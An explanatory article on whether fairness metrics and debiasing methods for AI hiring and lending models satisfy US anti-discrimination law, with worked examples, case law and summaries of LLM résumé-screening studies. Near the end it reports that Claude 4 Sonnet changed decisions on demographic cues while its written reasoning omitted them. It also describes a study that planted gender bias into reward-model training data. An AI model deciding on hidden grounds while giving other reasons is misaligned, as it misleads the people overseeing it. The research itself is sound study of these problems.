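# Do the fairness metrics used to fine-tune AI models match what anti-discrimination law requires?

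## What do fairness metrics measure, and what does discrimination law prohibit?

A fairness metric compares a model's decisions across groups of people. Anti-discrimination statutes and court rulings forbid employers, lenders and others to disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race or sex. Both are relevant when a company uses a model to sort job applicants or borrowers. Engineers can measure the gap between groups and train the model to narrow it. The metrics come from statistics and the legal tests grew out of lawsuits, many of them about written exams, so a narrower gap does not necessarily make the model lawful.

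Fine-tuning is one way to narrow the gap. It means training an existing model further, on chosen data or with a chosen objective, to change how it behaves on a task. A firm might further train a general language model on old résumés and the hiring decisions that followed, and add to the training objective a penalty that grows with the gap between men and women.

Protected attributes are characteristics, such as race and sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. The list varies by statute, and age and disability have federal statutes of their own. Xiang and Raji (2019) point out in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* that the law works symmetrically on race and gender, and that white men brought many of the landmark cases. Engineers therefore misread American law when they take the term to mean membership of a minority, as they often do. A correction that helps one group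 at another's expense can lead members of the other group to sue.

### Four metrics and one résumé screener

Suppose an employer uses a model to screen 1,500 résumés, 1,000 from group A and 500 from group B. In group A, 400 applicants could do the job well, and in group B, 150 could. The base rate (the share of a group that actually has the outcome the model predicts) is therefore 40% in A and 30% in B. The model selects 300 people from A, of whom 240 are qualified, and 105 people from B, of whom 75 are qualified.

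| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 150 |
| Selected | 300 | 105 |
| Selected and qualified | 240 | 75 |
| Selected but not qualified | 60 | 30 |
| Selection rate (selected ÷ applicants) | 30% | 21% |
| True positive rate (selected and qualified ÷ all qualified) | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate (selected but not qualified ÷ all unqualified) | 10% | 8.6% |
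| Qualified share of those selected | 80% | 71% |

Each metric below requires a certain quantity to be equal in both groups. In the formulas, P(x | y) means the probability of x among the people for whom y is true.

Demographic parity asks for equal selection rates:

P(selected | A) = P(selected | B)

The screener fails parity because it picks 30% of group A and 21% of group B. The gap is nine percentage points and the ratio is 0.70. That ratio falls short of the four-fifths rule, a 1978 rule of thumb by which federal agencies treat a ratio under 0.8 as a warning sign. If the screener picked the same number of people from group A, it would have to pick 150 from group B to reach parity, 45 more than it does now.

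Demographic parity does not restrict which members of each group are selected. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, a guide that accompanies an open-source software toolkit, cites a textbook example by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan in which a company hires at the same rate from two groups but chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. If the screener similarly picked its 150 people from group B at random, about 45 of them would be qualified, compared with 240 of the 300 from group A. The selection rates would still match, but group B's recruits would build a bad track record because they had been chosen at random.

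Equal opportunity looks only at the qualified:

P(selected | qualified, A) = P(selected | qualified, B)

The screener selects 60% of qualified applicants in group A and 50% in group B. To raise group B's rate to 60%, it would have to select 15 of the 75 qualified group B applicants it now rejects.

Equalized odds keeps that condition and adds a second one for the unqualified:

P(selected | not qualified, A) = P(selected | not qualified, B)

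The false positive rates here are 10% and 8.6%. A false positive in hiring benefits the applicant, who gets an interview that a perfect screener would have refused, whereas one in a model that predicts reoffending harms the person wrongly flagged. The same formula can therefore guard against quite different harms. Fairlearn combines the two conditions into one figure by reporting the larger of the two differences, which is ten percentage points for the screener.

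A model can satisfy equalized odds and still fail demographic parity whenever base rates differ, although the Fairlearn guide calls equalized odds stricter and it does constrain more quantities. Suppose engineers retrain the screener until group B has the same error rates as group A, so that equalized odds holds exactly. The screener would then select 60% of group B's 150 qualified people (90) and 10% of its 350 unqualified people (35). Group B's selection rate would be 125 of 500, or 25%, still short of 30%.

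Calibration within groups concerns what a score means once the model has produced it:

P(qualified | score s, A) = P(qualified | score s, B), for every score s

Calibration requires that if 70% of the group A applicants with a certain score are qualified, 70% of the group B applicants with that score are too. The example screener's score has only two values, yes and no. Among the applicants it accepts, 80% of group A and 71% of group B are qualified. Among those it rejects, 23% of group A (160 of 700) and 19% of group B (75 of 395) are qualified. So calibration fails for both answers.

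The screener also fails on the qualified share of those selected, and in the opposite direction. Its true positive rates suggest that it is too hard on group B, since it misses a larger share of the qualified candidates there. But in the same 1,500 decisions, a larger share of the people it selects from group B are unqualified, which suggests that it is too easy on them. Retraining for equalized odds hardly helps with this second problem. Of the 125 people then selected from group B, 90 are qualified, or 72%, compared with 80% in group A.

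All of these figures except the selection rates depend on knowing who is qualified, which an employer rarely does. It has to use a proxy, perhaps the ratings that past managers gave to past hires. If those managers underrated group B, the true number of qualified applicants is higher than 150 and the error rates in the table are wrong. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on who is labeled qualified. The Fairlearn guide recommends it mainly where the data are inaccurate or accurately reflect an unjust world. However, it can call for equal selection rates even where the groups differ on something the job requires.

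### Intent and effect

The two federal statutes that matter most for hiring and lending are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which governs employment, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which governs lending. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII. According to the EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, the statute applies to unions, employment agencies and any employer with at least 15 workers, and it bars them from discriminating by race, sex, religion, color or national origin. The United States Code's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2020) prohibits discrimination on the same grounds in "any aspect of a credit transaction" and adds marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith exercise of consumer credit rights.

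Disparate treatment, one of two kinds of violation that lawyers distinguish, means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. The Supreme Court majority in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) said that the plaintiff must establish "a discriminatory intent or motive". Employers rarely state such a motive, so courts let plaintiffs prove it with circumstantial evidence. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a chapter in the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes one common sequence. The applicant first shows that she belongs to a protected class, was qualified, and was turned down for a job that then stayed open or went to someone outside the class. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for rejecting her, and the applicant must prove that this reason is a pretext.

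An employer violates Title VII if race or sex was "a motivating factor" in an employment decision, even if other factors also played a part. The statute also expressly bars employers from defending intentional discrimination as a business necessity.

Software can supply unusually direct evidence of disparate treatment, because a discriminatory rule may be written into its code. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) collects 15 civil enforcement actions over algorithms in the United States. In one of them, the EEOC alleged that recruiting software at the tutoring company iTutor rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Such a cut-off is an explicit age rule. The company settled, so the case produced no ruling on the point.

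Intent is harder to apply to most models, which contain no rule as explicit as iTutor's alleged cut-offs. Machine-learning papers tend to equate disparate treatment with using the protected attribute as a model input. Xiang and Raji call that view "highly contestable", because an algorithm has no motives and the legal question is what motivated the people who built or deployed it. They may go too far when they doubt that the concept applies to the non-human parts of a system at all. If the allegation against iTutor is right, a person chose the cut-offs, and the code would be the best record of that choice.

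### *Griggs v. Duke Power*

Disparate impact covers neutral practices that fall harder on a protected group and lack an adequate justification, and it requires no proof of motive. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 did not expressly mention it, but the Supreme Court read it into the Act in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. All the later doctrine follows the pattern of that case's facts.

Duke Power ran a generating station at Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Before Title VII took effect on July 2, 1965, the company confined Black employees to the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other operating departments. The company already required a high school diploma for most of those better jobs. On the day the law took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees who wanted to work outside Labor. One was supposed to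 measure general intelligence and the other mechanical comprehension. The company set passing scores that about half of high school graduates nationwide would have failed.

The opinion gives the disparity in a footnote (FindLaw, 2024). According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had finished high school. In a separate EEOC matter, 58% of white test-takers and 6% of Black test-takers had passed a battery of tests that included both of Duke's. None of these figures came from the plant, so the footnote lacks the data needed to compute demographic parity for Duke Power's requirements. The Court reached its decision without that data.

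The lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose behind the requirements, and the Court of Appeals had upheld them for that reason. The Supreme Court did not overturn that finding, but it ruled for the employees without dissent. Chief Justice Burger wrote that "the touchstone is business necessity", meaning that a practice that excludes Black workers is unlawful if the employer cannot show that it relates to job performance. Duke Power could not show this. It had adopted the requirements without studying whether they predicted anything, on a general belief that they would improve the quality of the workforce. White employees without diplomas who had been hired before the diploma rule were doing their jobs well and being promoted.

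The disparity exposed the tests to legal challenge, and the company lost because it had not shown that they identified people who could do the job. Under the reasoning of *Griggs*, even a gap of 58% to 6% would not have made the tests unlawful if the company had shown this. The Court added that Congress had not ordered employers to prefer less qualified people because of their minority origins.

Lawyers still disagree about the purpose of disparate impact doctrine. Some see it as a way to catch hidden intent through its effects, and the timing of Duke Power's new tests supports that account. Others think it serves distributive justice by removing unjustified inequalities whatever their origin, which is supported by the Court's remark that the plaintiffs had long received inferior education in segregated schools. The disagreement affects how far a fairness metric could ever substitute for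 the law. A gap in selection rates is a clue that needs explaining if the aim is to detect intent, but if the aim is to reduce inequality, the gap is a large part of the wrong itself, and demographic parity looks much closer to what the law requires. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* reports a common view that the distributive aim has faded over the years.

### The three steps since 1991

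*Griggs* placed the burden of justification on the employer. In 1989 the Supreme Court lightened that burden in *Wards Cove v. Atonio*. The majority held that an employer had to produce some evidence of a justification for its practice (the burden of production), but did not have to convince the judge or jury that the justification was more likely true than not (the burden of persuasion). The plaintiff then had to disprove it.

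Congress overruled that part of the decision two years later with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII as section 703(k). The section uses the word "demonstrates" for what each side must do, and the Act defines that word as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion. A disparate impact case now proceeds in three steps.

The plaintiff must first demonstrate that the employer "uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact". The final make-up of the workforce is not enough. If hiring involves a résumé screen, a test and an interview, she has to show which of them causes the disparity, unless she can convince the court that the elements are "not capable of separation for analysis", in which case the court may treat the whole process as one practice. With the résumé screener, she would start from the 21% and 30% selection rates,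 but it is less clear exactly what she should name as the practice. The textbook chapter notes that courts developed this requirement when most cases concerned written tests, and that a model with a great many inputs has no obvious component to single out. The exception for inseparable elements looks like a way around this problem, since it would let her challenge the model as a whole.

The cause of a disparity can be hard to establish from overall rates. The Fairlearn guide cites graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, where men had a higher overall admission rate than women. The pattern mostly disappeared within individual departments. Of 85 departments, four showed a bias against women and six a bias against men. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. The university-wide gap was real, but it did not identify any practice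 that had caused it. The screener's gap might disappear in the same way if group B had applied mainly for the posts with the fewest openings. If the employer demonstrates that the practice does not cause the disparity, it does not have to justify the practice.

If the plaintiff succeeds, the burden shifts to the employer to demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The maker of the résumé screener would probably point to the last row of the table. Of the people selected, 80% in group A and 71% in group B are qualified, against base rates of 40% and 30%, so the screener does far better than chance in both groups. The strength of that evidence depends on what the employer counted as "qualified" and whether it relates to the job. Duke Power's tests were professionally designed, but that did not show that they were related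 to the job.

At the last step, the plaintiff can win even if the practice is job related. She must demonstrate that an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate needs with less disparate impact, and the employer must refuse to adopt it. She might propose, for example, the retrained screener that picks 125 people from group B. The statute gives "alternative employment practice" the meaning it had in the law on June 4, 1989, the day before the *Wards Cove* decision.

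In principle, this sequence favours plaintiffs more than the 1989 version did, but they still have to produce extensive evidence about a business they do not run. The chapter cites the legal scholar Katie Eyer, who reports that only four of every 100 discrimination plaintiffs who litigate to a conclusion obtain any relief. That figure is a poor guide to the odds for any one claim, because it includes treatment claims as well as impact claims and leaves out settlements, where many of the stronger cases presumably end. It does suggest that a plaintiff needs much more than a bad score on a fairness metric to win a judgment.

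The credit statute has no counterpart to section 703(k), and it is now disputed whether the statute covers disparate impact at all. The federal consumer finance regulator dropped the theory in a rule effective July 21, 2026, which Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) covered in April.

### A number and a sequence of proof

Some machine-learning papers use "disparate impact" to mean a failure of demographic parity. Xiang and Raji object that unequal outcomes are only the first step of a disparate-impact case, and the wording of section 703(k) supports them, since it contains no threshold or formula. A metric is a number computed from decisions, group labels and sometimes true outcomes. Under the legal test, a court considers a practice, what it caused, why the employer uses it and what else the employer could have used, and one party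 has the burden of proof on each question. The textbook chapter makes the more general point that American discrimination law is concerned mainly with processes and only secondarily with the statistical properties of their results.

Two hypothetical employers have screeners that produce exactly the counts in the table. One has studied its own staff and can show that the résumé features its model relies on are associated with good performance in the job. The other bought its model ready-made and never checked for that association. Every fairness metric is the same for both employers, but the first may well defeat a disparate impact claim, while the second is in roughly the same position as Duke Power.

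Demographic parity does not protect an employer from liability either. An employer could equalise selection rates by removing 90 people from group A's list because of their race. Demographic parity would then hold at 21% for each group, but all 90 could sue for disparate treatment, and business necessity is not a defence to that claim.

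## How is a model fine-tuned to be fairer, and how well does it work?

An employer who strikes 90 names off a list changes the model's decisions after the fact. Developers can also intervene earlier, by changing the data a model learns from or the objective it is trained to optimize. "Debiasing" means any change to data, training or outputs that aims to reduce a measured gap between groups. Debiasing methods differ in which metric they improve and in when they need to know an applicant's race or sex. That timing matters a lot to whether a method is lawful.

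### Changing the training data

Reweighting changes how much each record counts in training without changing the record itself. Suppose the 1,500 applicants to the résumé screener above were its training data. Of these, 550 are qualified, or 36.7%. If qualification had nothing to do with group, about 183 of group B's 500 applicants would be qualified, but only 150 are. The developer therefore gives each of those 150 a weight of 183 ÷ 150, or 1.22, so that a mistake about one of them counts 1.22 times as much in training. The same calculation gives 0.92 for qualified applicants in group A, 1.06 for A's unqualified applicants and 0.90 for B's. In the weighted data, both groups have a base rate of 36.7%. This corrects the data if past managers underrated group B, but if their ratings were right, it trains the model on data that misrepresents the applicants.

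Other methods rewrite the records, which for text usually means swapping names and pronouns. The developer copies each résumé, replaces a woman's name and pronouns with a man's in the copy (or the reverse), keeps the original hiring label and trains on both versions. Across the enlarged data set, the name no longer predicts the label, so relying on it no longer reduces the model's errors.

Swapping names leaves proxies in place. These are inputs that are not protected attributes but carry much of the same information. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 4,000 variants of 100 neutral résumés, made for Singapore. The variants used languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to hint at four ethnicities and two genders. The models inferred both attributes well, and the listed languages alone were enough to infer ethnicity. The models also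 favoured the markers of Chinese and Caucasian men.

With tabular data, a developer can target the proxies themselves. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares debiasing techniques, including two that do this. One uses linear regression to find the features that correlate with sex or race and removes the correlated part. The other, correlation tuning, adjusts the training data to weaken the association between the protected attribute and the outcome.

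### Changing the training objective

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, θ, in small steps that reduce a loss, which is a figure that grows with the model's errors. A developer can add the group gap to that figure:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · G(θ)

L_task is the ordinary loss on the task, G is the gap, and λ (lambda) sets how much weight the gap gets. For demographic parity, G might be the absolute difference between group A's average score and group B's. Developers use scores here because a slight change in θ either leaves a count of yes and no decisions unchanged or makes it jump, so the count gives little indication of how to adjust θ. For equal opportunity, G would compare average scores among qualified applicants only, so any errors in the labels would affect it.

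Raising λ makes training favor a smaller gap over fewer errors. Suppose one model has a task loss of 0.50 and a gap of 0.09, and another has a task loss of 0.52 and a gap of 0.04. At λ = 0.1 their totals are 0.509 and 0.524, so the more accurate model has the lower total. At λ = 1 the totals are 0.59 and 0.56, so the model with the smaller gap does. The totals are equal at λ = 0.4. If λ is very large, the lowest total may belong to a model that has almost no gap because it gives everybody nearly the same score, which makes it useless. Training can also close the gap in either direction, because lowering group A's scores reduces G just as well as raising group B's.

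It is hard to know in advance what gap a given λ will produce. Training under a fairness constraint avoids this by fixing the gap instead of its price:

minimise L_task(θ) subject to G(θ) ≤ ε

The developer chooses the largest tolerable gap, ε, perhaps two percentage points. A common algorithm then raises λ when the gap exceeds ε and lowers it when the gap is smaller than ε. A manager can understand a limit of two points more easily than a λ of 0.4. However, the algorithm enforces the limit on the training data, and the gap among new applicants may be larger.

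Adversarial training adds a second network, the adversary, which learns to predict each applicant's protected attribute from the first network's score. The first network is trained to predict the outcome accurately while making the adversary's predictions worse. If the adversary does no better than chance, the scores carry little information about group, which is close to demographic parity. A developer who wants equalized odds also gives the adversary the true outcome, so the score helps the adversary only if it differs by group among people with the same true outcome.

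Adversarial training has had uneven results. In experiments by Li and colleagues, it cut the demographic parity gap between men and women on census data from 18.1 percentage points to 4.8, but widened the equal opportunity gap from 9.6 points to 21.8. On data about criminal defendants, it widened the demographic parity gap between men and women from 28.4 points to 34.8.

### Reward models and preference tuning

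Developers often train language models on judgments about which of two answers is better. A reward model is a separate model that learns to predict those judgments by giving each answer a score, called a reward. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two answers' rewards and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If answer 1's reward is one point higher, people have a 73% chance of preferring it. The developer then fine-tunes the language model towards answers with high rewards. Some forms of preference tuning skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs of answers. To pursue fairness, the developer might mark an answer as worse if it relies on a stereotype, or if it recommends something different when the name on a résumé is changed.

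Fine-tuning on preferences can add bias to a model as well as remove it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) adds measured amounts of gender bias to a few hundred hiring preferences and trains reward models on them. Each reward model picks one answer for each of 2,000 prompts, which present 1,000 hiring cases once with a female name and once with a male name. The paper then fine-tunes a language model on those answers and 210 general examples. If the people who supply preferences are biased, their bias could reach a model the same way, even if nobody wrote a rule about sex.

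### Group-specific cutoffs

The last option is to change the cutoff without changing the model. If the screener scores applicants out of 100 and selects those above 70, the employer could lower group B's cutoff until 150 of its members pass instead of 105. A more limited version changes only the decisions close to the cutoff, where the model's predictions are least certain.

These adjustments can greatly reduce the measured gap between groups. On the defendant data, Li and colleagues started with a parity gap of 28.4 points between the sexes and an accuracy of 64.6%. An adjustment that equalises error rates reduced the gap to 4.0 points and accuracy to 60.9%. Changing only the borderline decisions reduced the gap to 5.7 points with no loss of accuracy. On the census data, however, the borderline method reduced accuracy from 84.9% to 77.6%.

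### When each method uses the protected attribute

| Method | In training | At the moment of decision | In testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting or resampling | Yes | No | Yes |
| Swapping names and pronouns | Only the cues in the text | No | Yes |
| Stripping proxies from features | Yes | Sometimes, to correct a new applicant's features in the same way | Yes |
| Penalty for the group gap | Yes | No | Yes |
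| Fairness constraint | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adversarial training | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reward model or preference tuning | Only if the preferences compare groups | No | Yes |
| Group-specific cutoffs | Not to train the model, but to set the cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Editing internal activations | Yes, though invented examples will do | No | Yes |
| Anti-bias instruction in the prompt | No | No | Yes |

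The last two rows are from the hiring experiments described below. Testing always needs the attribute, because computing a gap between groups requires knowing who is in each group. A "no" in the middle column means that the system can decide without a field for race or sex, though it may still pick up much of the same information from proxies. A later section discusses whether a developer who uses the attribute only in training complies with the law.

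### Fine-tuned language models against conventional methods

Li and colleagues compared language models with conventional methods on three standard data sets. The tasks were to predict which people in 48,842 census records earn more than $50,000, which of 6,172 defendants in the COMPAS data will reoffend, and which of 30,000 credit customers will default. They tested eight conventional debiasing methods on four types of ordinary model, using 80% of each data set for training and the rest for testing.

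The researchers first tested GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning. They gave it each record written as a sentence, along with 16 solved examples chosen with fairness in mind. The conventional methods had gaps 48% to 60% smaller, depending on the metric, and 11% higher accuracy. They still did better on the census data when the researchers replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5 or any of three other stronger models.

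Fine-tuning made up most of the difference. The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini and the smaller open model Qwen2.5-7B on the full training data, once without corrections and once with each of three conventional data corrections. Models trained on corrected data had gaps 42% to 54% smaller than prompting had produced. Their gaps were also roughly 40% smaller than those of models trained on uncorrected data, though their accuracy was about 2% lower. Fine-tuned language models had a smaller average gap than the conventional methods in 11 of 18 comparisons, but their advantage was not statistically significant in any of them. Each fine-tuning run cost about $8 and took about an hour.

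The averages hide large differences between methods, as the results for GPT-4o-mini show. Balanced accuracy in this table is the average of the model's accuracy for people with the favourable outcome and its accuracy for people without it. A model that gives everyone the same answer scores 50%. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Training data for GPT-4o-mini | Census, by sex: balanced accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | COMPAS, by race: balanced accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
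|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 79.4% | 16.8 | 5.5 | 67.0% | 43.2 | 61.8 |
| Correlation tuning | 79.6% | 16.1 | 3.1 | 66.3% | 11.7 | 5.1 |
| Regression method | 57.4% | 1.7 | 6.9 | 59.8% | 8.7 | 15.2 |
| Adjusted protected attribute | 77.7% | 13.3 | 1.6 | 66.7% | 20.9 | 15.6 |

Correlation tuning almost eliminated a very large equal opportunity gap on COMPAS with very little loss of performance, but it barely changed the parity gap on the census data. The regression method nearly closed that parity gap, but the resulting model hardly distinguished high earners from anyone else. Setting λ too high causes the same failure. The regression method had the best parity result in the column, so a developer who looked only at that gap would have missed the problem.

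Fine-tuning a language model without a fairness step can also leave a large gap between groups. On COMPAS, it left a parity gap of 43.2 points by race, compared with 28.7 for ordinary models without debiasing. An employer that fine-tunes a language model this way on its own past decisions could well end up with a wider gap than an older kind of model would have produced.

The study is better evidence of how the methods rank than of the size of any one effect. The researchers used a single split of the data for fine-tuning and repeated only the evaluation, so the figures give little indication of how much results would vary with another training run. All three data sets are also tabular, whereas a résumé is free text, where conventional methods may lose their advantage.

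### Scoring the reasoning

In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small reward model to judge whether a step in another model's written reasoning is biased. They did not change the model that makes the decisions.

The training data came from four Llama models reasoning through 4,395 questions from a benchmark about social stereotypes, which produced 255,000 reasoning steps. GPT-4o-mini labeled 53,500 of the steps biased and the rest unbiased. When three of the researchers checked samples of 100 steps, GPT-4o-mini agreed with them 75% of the time, while they agreed with one another 88% of the time.

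For each decision, the deciding model writes 32 separate chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer. The reward model scores every step between 0 and 1, and the average over a chain is its fairness score, r. A weighted vote then picks the final answer, with each chain's weight proportional to exp(r/τ). The setting τ controls how much fairness counts, and the researchers mostly used 0.2. In one COMPAS case, a chain that treated race as neutral scored 0.931 and one that cited the defendant's race as a risk factor scored 0.699, so the first had about 3.2 times the weight of the second.

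Compared with simpler ways of using the same model, the method cut the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants by 25% to 75%, without losing accuracy. It reduced disparities by religion and sexual orientation in online comment moderation by up to 40%. It also narrowed the gender gap by more than 20% in guessing people's occupations from their online biographies, though that task differs from deciding whom to interview. When Mistral 7B was the deciding model instead, the equal opportunity gap on COMPAS was larger than under a plain majority vote, although the equalized odds gap was smaller.

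The scorer mainly detects bias that appears in words, and sometimes does so poorly. It gave nearly the same score to a chain of reasoning that mentioned a racial stereotype but reached its conclusion on other grounds (0.7443) as to one that used the stereotype in its conclusion (0.7450). Hall and colleagues expect it to miss bias that is visible only in statistical patterns.

### What language models do with résumés

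Auditors usually test hiring models by submitting the same résumé under different names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models this way, using 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles per model and asking for a yes or no on whether to give each candidate a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for candidates with distinctively white names than for those with distinctively Black names. An earlier field experiment found a gap of 1.6 points among human recruiters at large American companies.

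Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models with data on sex favoured women, by up to 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from post-training, when developers adjust a model's behaviour with methods such as preference tuning. This is plausible, but they compared finished models rather than varying the training, and only one model in the panel dates from 2023. If they are right, fairness tuning has sometimes overcorrected. The law applies equally whichever group is favoured, so a preference for Black or female candidates is in principle no safer legally than the opposite preference.

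More realistic prompts can reveal much larger gaps in how often models select candidates of different groups for interview. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave seven commercial and open models one of four instructions not to discriminate. With a bare prompt, the instructions kept gaps by race close to zero. They then added the name, location and published culture description of a real company, such as Meta. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates, and the gap for the open model Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11. Across all settings, gaps reached up to 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

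Asking the models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning didn't mention race or sex in any of those cases. A reward model scoring that reasoning would therefore have had no sign of bias to penalize.

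Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it reads. They ran invented examples through the model, averaged the activations for each group and took the difference between the averages as a "direction" for race or sex. When the model read a résumé, they moved its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups. This brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below one. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college alumni network. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models and by 3.7 points for the worst-affected model. The method changes the model while it runs, so it is an alternative to fine-tuning. It also requires access to the model's internals, which employers who rent a commercial model rarely have.

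Which group a model favours can depend on what it has to produce. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in versions for two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. All five gave the male versions higher salaries, by 0.98% to 2.82% on average. Part of the gap came from wording, because the résumés described men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic". With the wording held constant, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert with fairness training. The models were mostly older ones, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini.

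Newer models do better on names, but their results vary between runs. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol on 572 CVs for 11 jobs and found no significant effect of gender, ethnicity or origin on scores or ranks. But when they reran the same CVs unchanged, on average 30% of Luna's five-person shortlists and 18% of Sol's changed. That much random variation could hide a small bias. JEV, a specialised model that gives almost the same answer every time, showed statistically significant group effects, but none exceeded 0.37 points out of 100.

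A model can also treat names equally and still be poor at judging candidates. On a separate set of CVs with known labels, Ul Haq and colleagues found that Luna and Sol would rank a suitable candidate above an unsuitable one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used an easier test, with pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all the other's qualifications and more. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96% of pairs, but many models fell short of 95%. Some also favoured Black and female candidates for software engineering jobs when the two résumés were equally good. An employer that had to justify its screener under the *Griggs* line of cases would need evidence that it identifies the better candidates as much as evidence about gaps between groups.

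### Why a good test result may not carry over

A model's score on a fairness metric depends on both the model and the people it was tested on. After retraining for equalized odds, the résumé screener selects 60% of qualified and 10% of unqualified applicants in both groups. Its overall selection rates are 30% for group A and 25% for group B, a ratio of 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule. If only 20% of next year's applicants from group B are qualified, instead of 30%, the same model will select 20% of them, and the ratio will drop to 0.67, which fails the rule.

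The way a test set is built can also make a model look fairer than it is. If half of each group in the test were qualified, the screener would select 35% of both and show no parity gap. Li and colleagues found that earlier studies of language models had often used test sets balanced in this way. When they tested the same prompting methods on random samples of the census data instead of balanced ones, the average parity gap grew by 138% and the equal opportunity gap by 50%.

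Audits with matched résumés are also limited, because they show only whether a name changes the decision when everything else is the same. Among real applicants, group membership is correlated with schooling, work history and much else, so a screener could ignore names and still select 30% of one group and 21% of another. *PopResume* (2026) points out that inserting a group marker into a résumé breaks these correlations, and it introduces résumé data that keep them.

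Whether a model selects both groups at equal rates also depends on the cutoff. If five applicants from group A score 95, 85, 75, 40 and 30, and five from group B score 80, 70, 65, 50 and 45, a cutoff of 60 selects three from each group. An employer that has fewer vacancies than expected and raises the cutoff to 82 would select two from group A and none from group B. A developer who tested parity only at 60 would miss this disparity.

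The prompt can also change a language model's results, and the employer usually writes it. It may include a company description, as in the Karvonen and Marks experiments, or a job advertisement. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), an audit of six open models, found that postings in assertive, "agentic" language lowered the scores of female candidates, while communal language partly reversed the effect. Postings with coded exclusionary language lowered the scores of non-white candidates considerably more. A vendor that tested its model with one set of advertisements could not be sure the results would hold for a client who writes them differently.

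Finally, a person often acts on the model's output. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people chose equally across groups without AI advice, but followed a racially biased AI's recommendations up to 90% of the time. Human judgment may therefore do little to correct biased recommendations, and it can also undo fair ones. Suppose the screener achieves demographic parity by passing 30% of each group, which is 300 people from group A and 150 from group B. If a recruiter then interviews 80 of those from group A and 20 of those from group B, 8% of group A's applicants get an interview but only 4% of group B's.

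## Is demographic parity or the four-fifths rule the legal test for disparate impact?

Neither is the legal test. At the first step of a disparate impact case, the plaintiff usually compares the selection rates of two groups, as both measures do. But the court then asks whether chance could explain the difference, whether it is large enough to matter, whether the plaintiff has counted the right people, and which practice caused it. The four-fifths rule bears only on the size of the difference. Federal agencies wrote it for their own investigators, and software developers later turned it into a metric and called it "disparate impact."

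### How a rule of thumb became a metric

Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the rule to a committee that was drafting guidance for California's fair employment agency in 1972. They found no official explanation for the figure of 80%. By one account, some of the drafters wanted 70% and others 90%, so they settled on the midpoint. The drafters wanted to begin with a statistical test, but the agency's staff had no practical way to run one and could easily divide one rate by another.

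In 1978 the EEOC faced up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to decide which to pursue first. That August, the EEOC (1978) and three other agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' four-fifths clause, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, and generally do not if it is above 80%.

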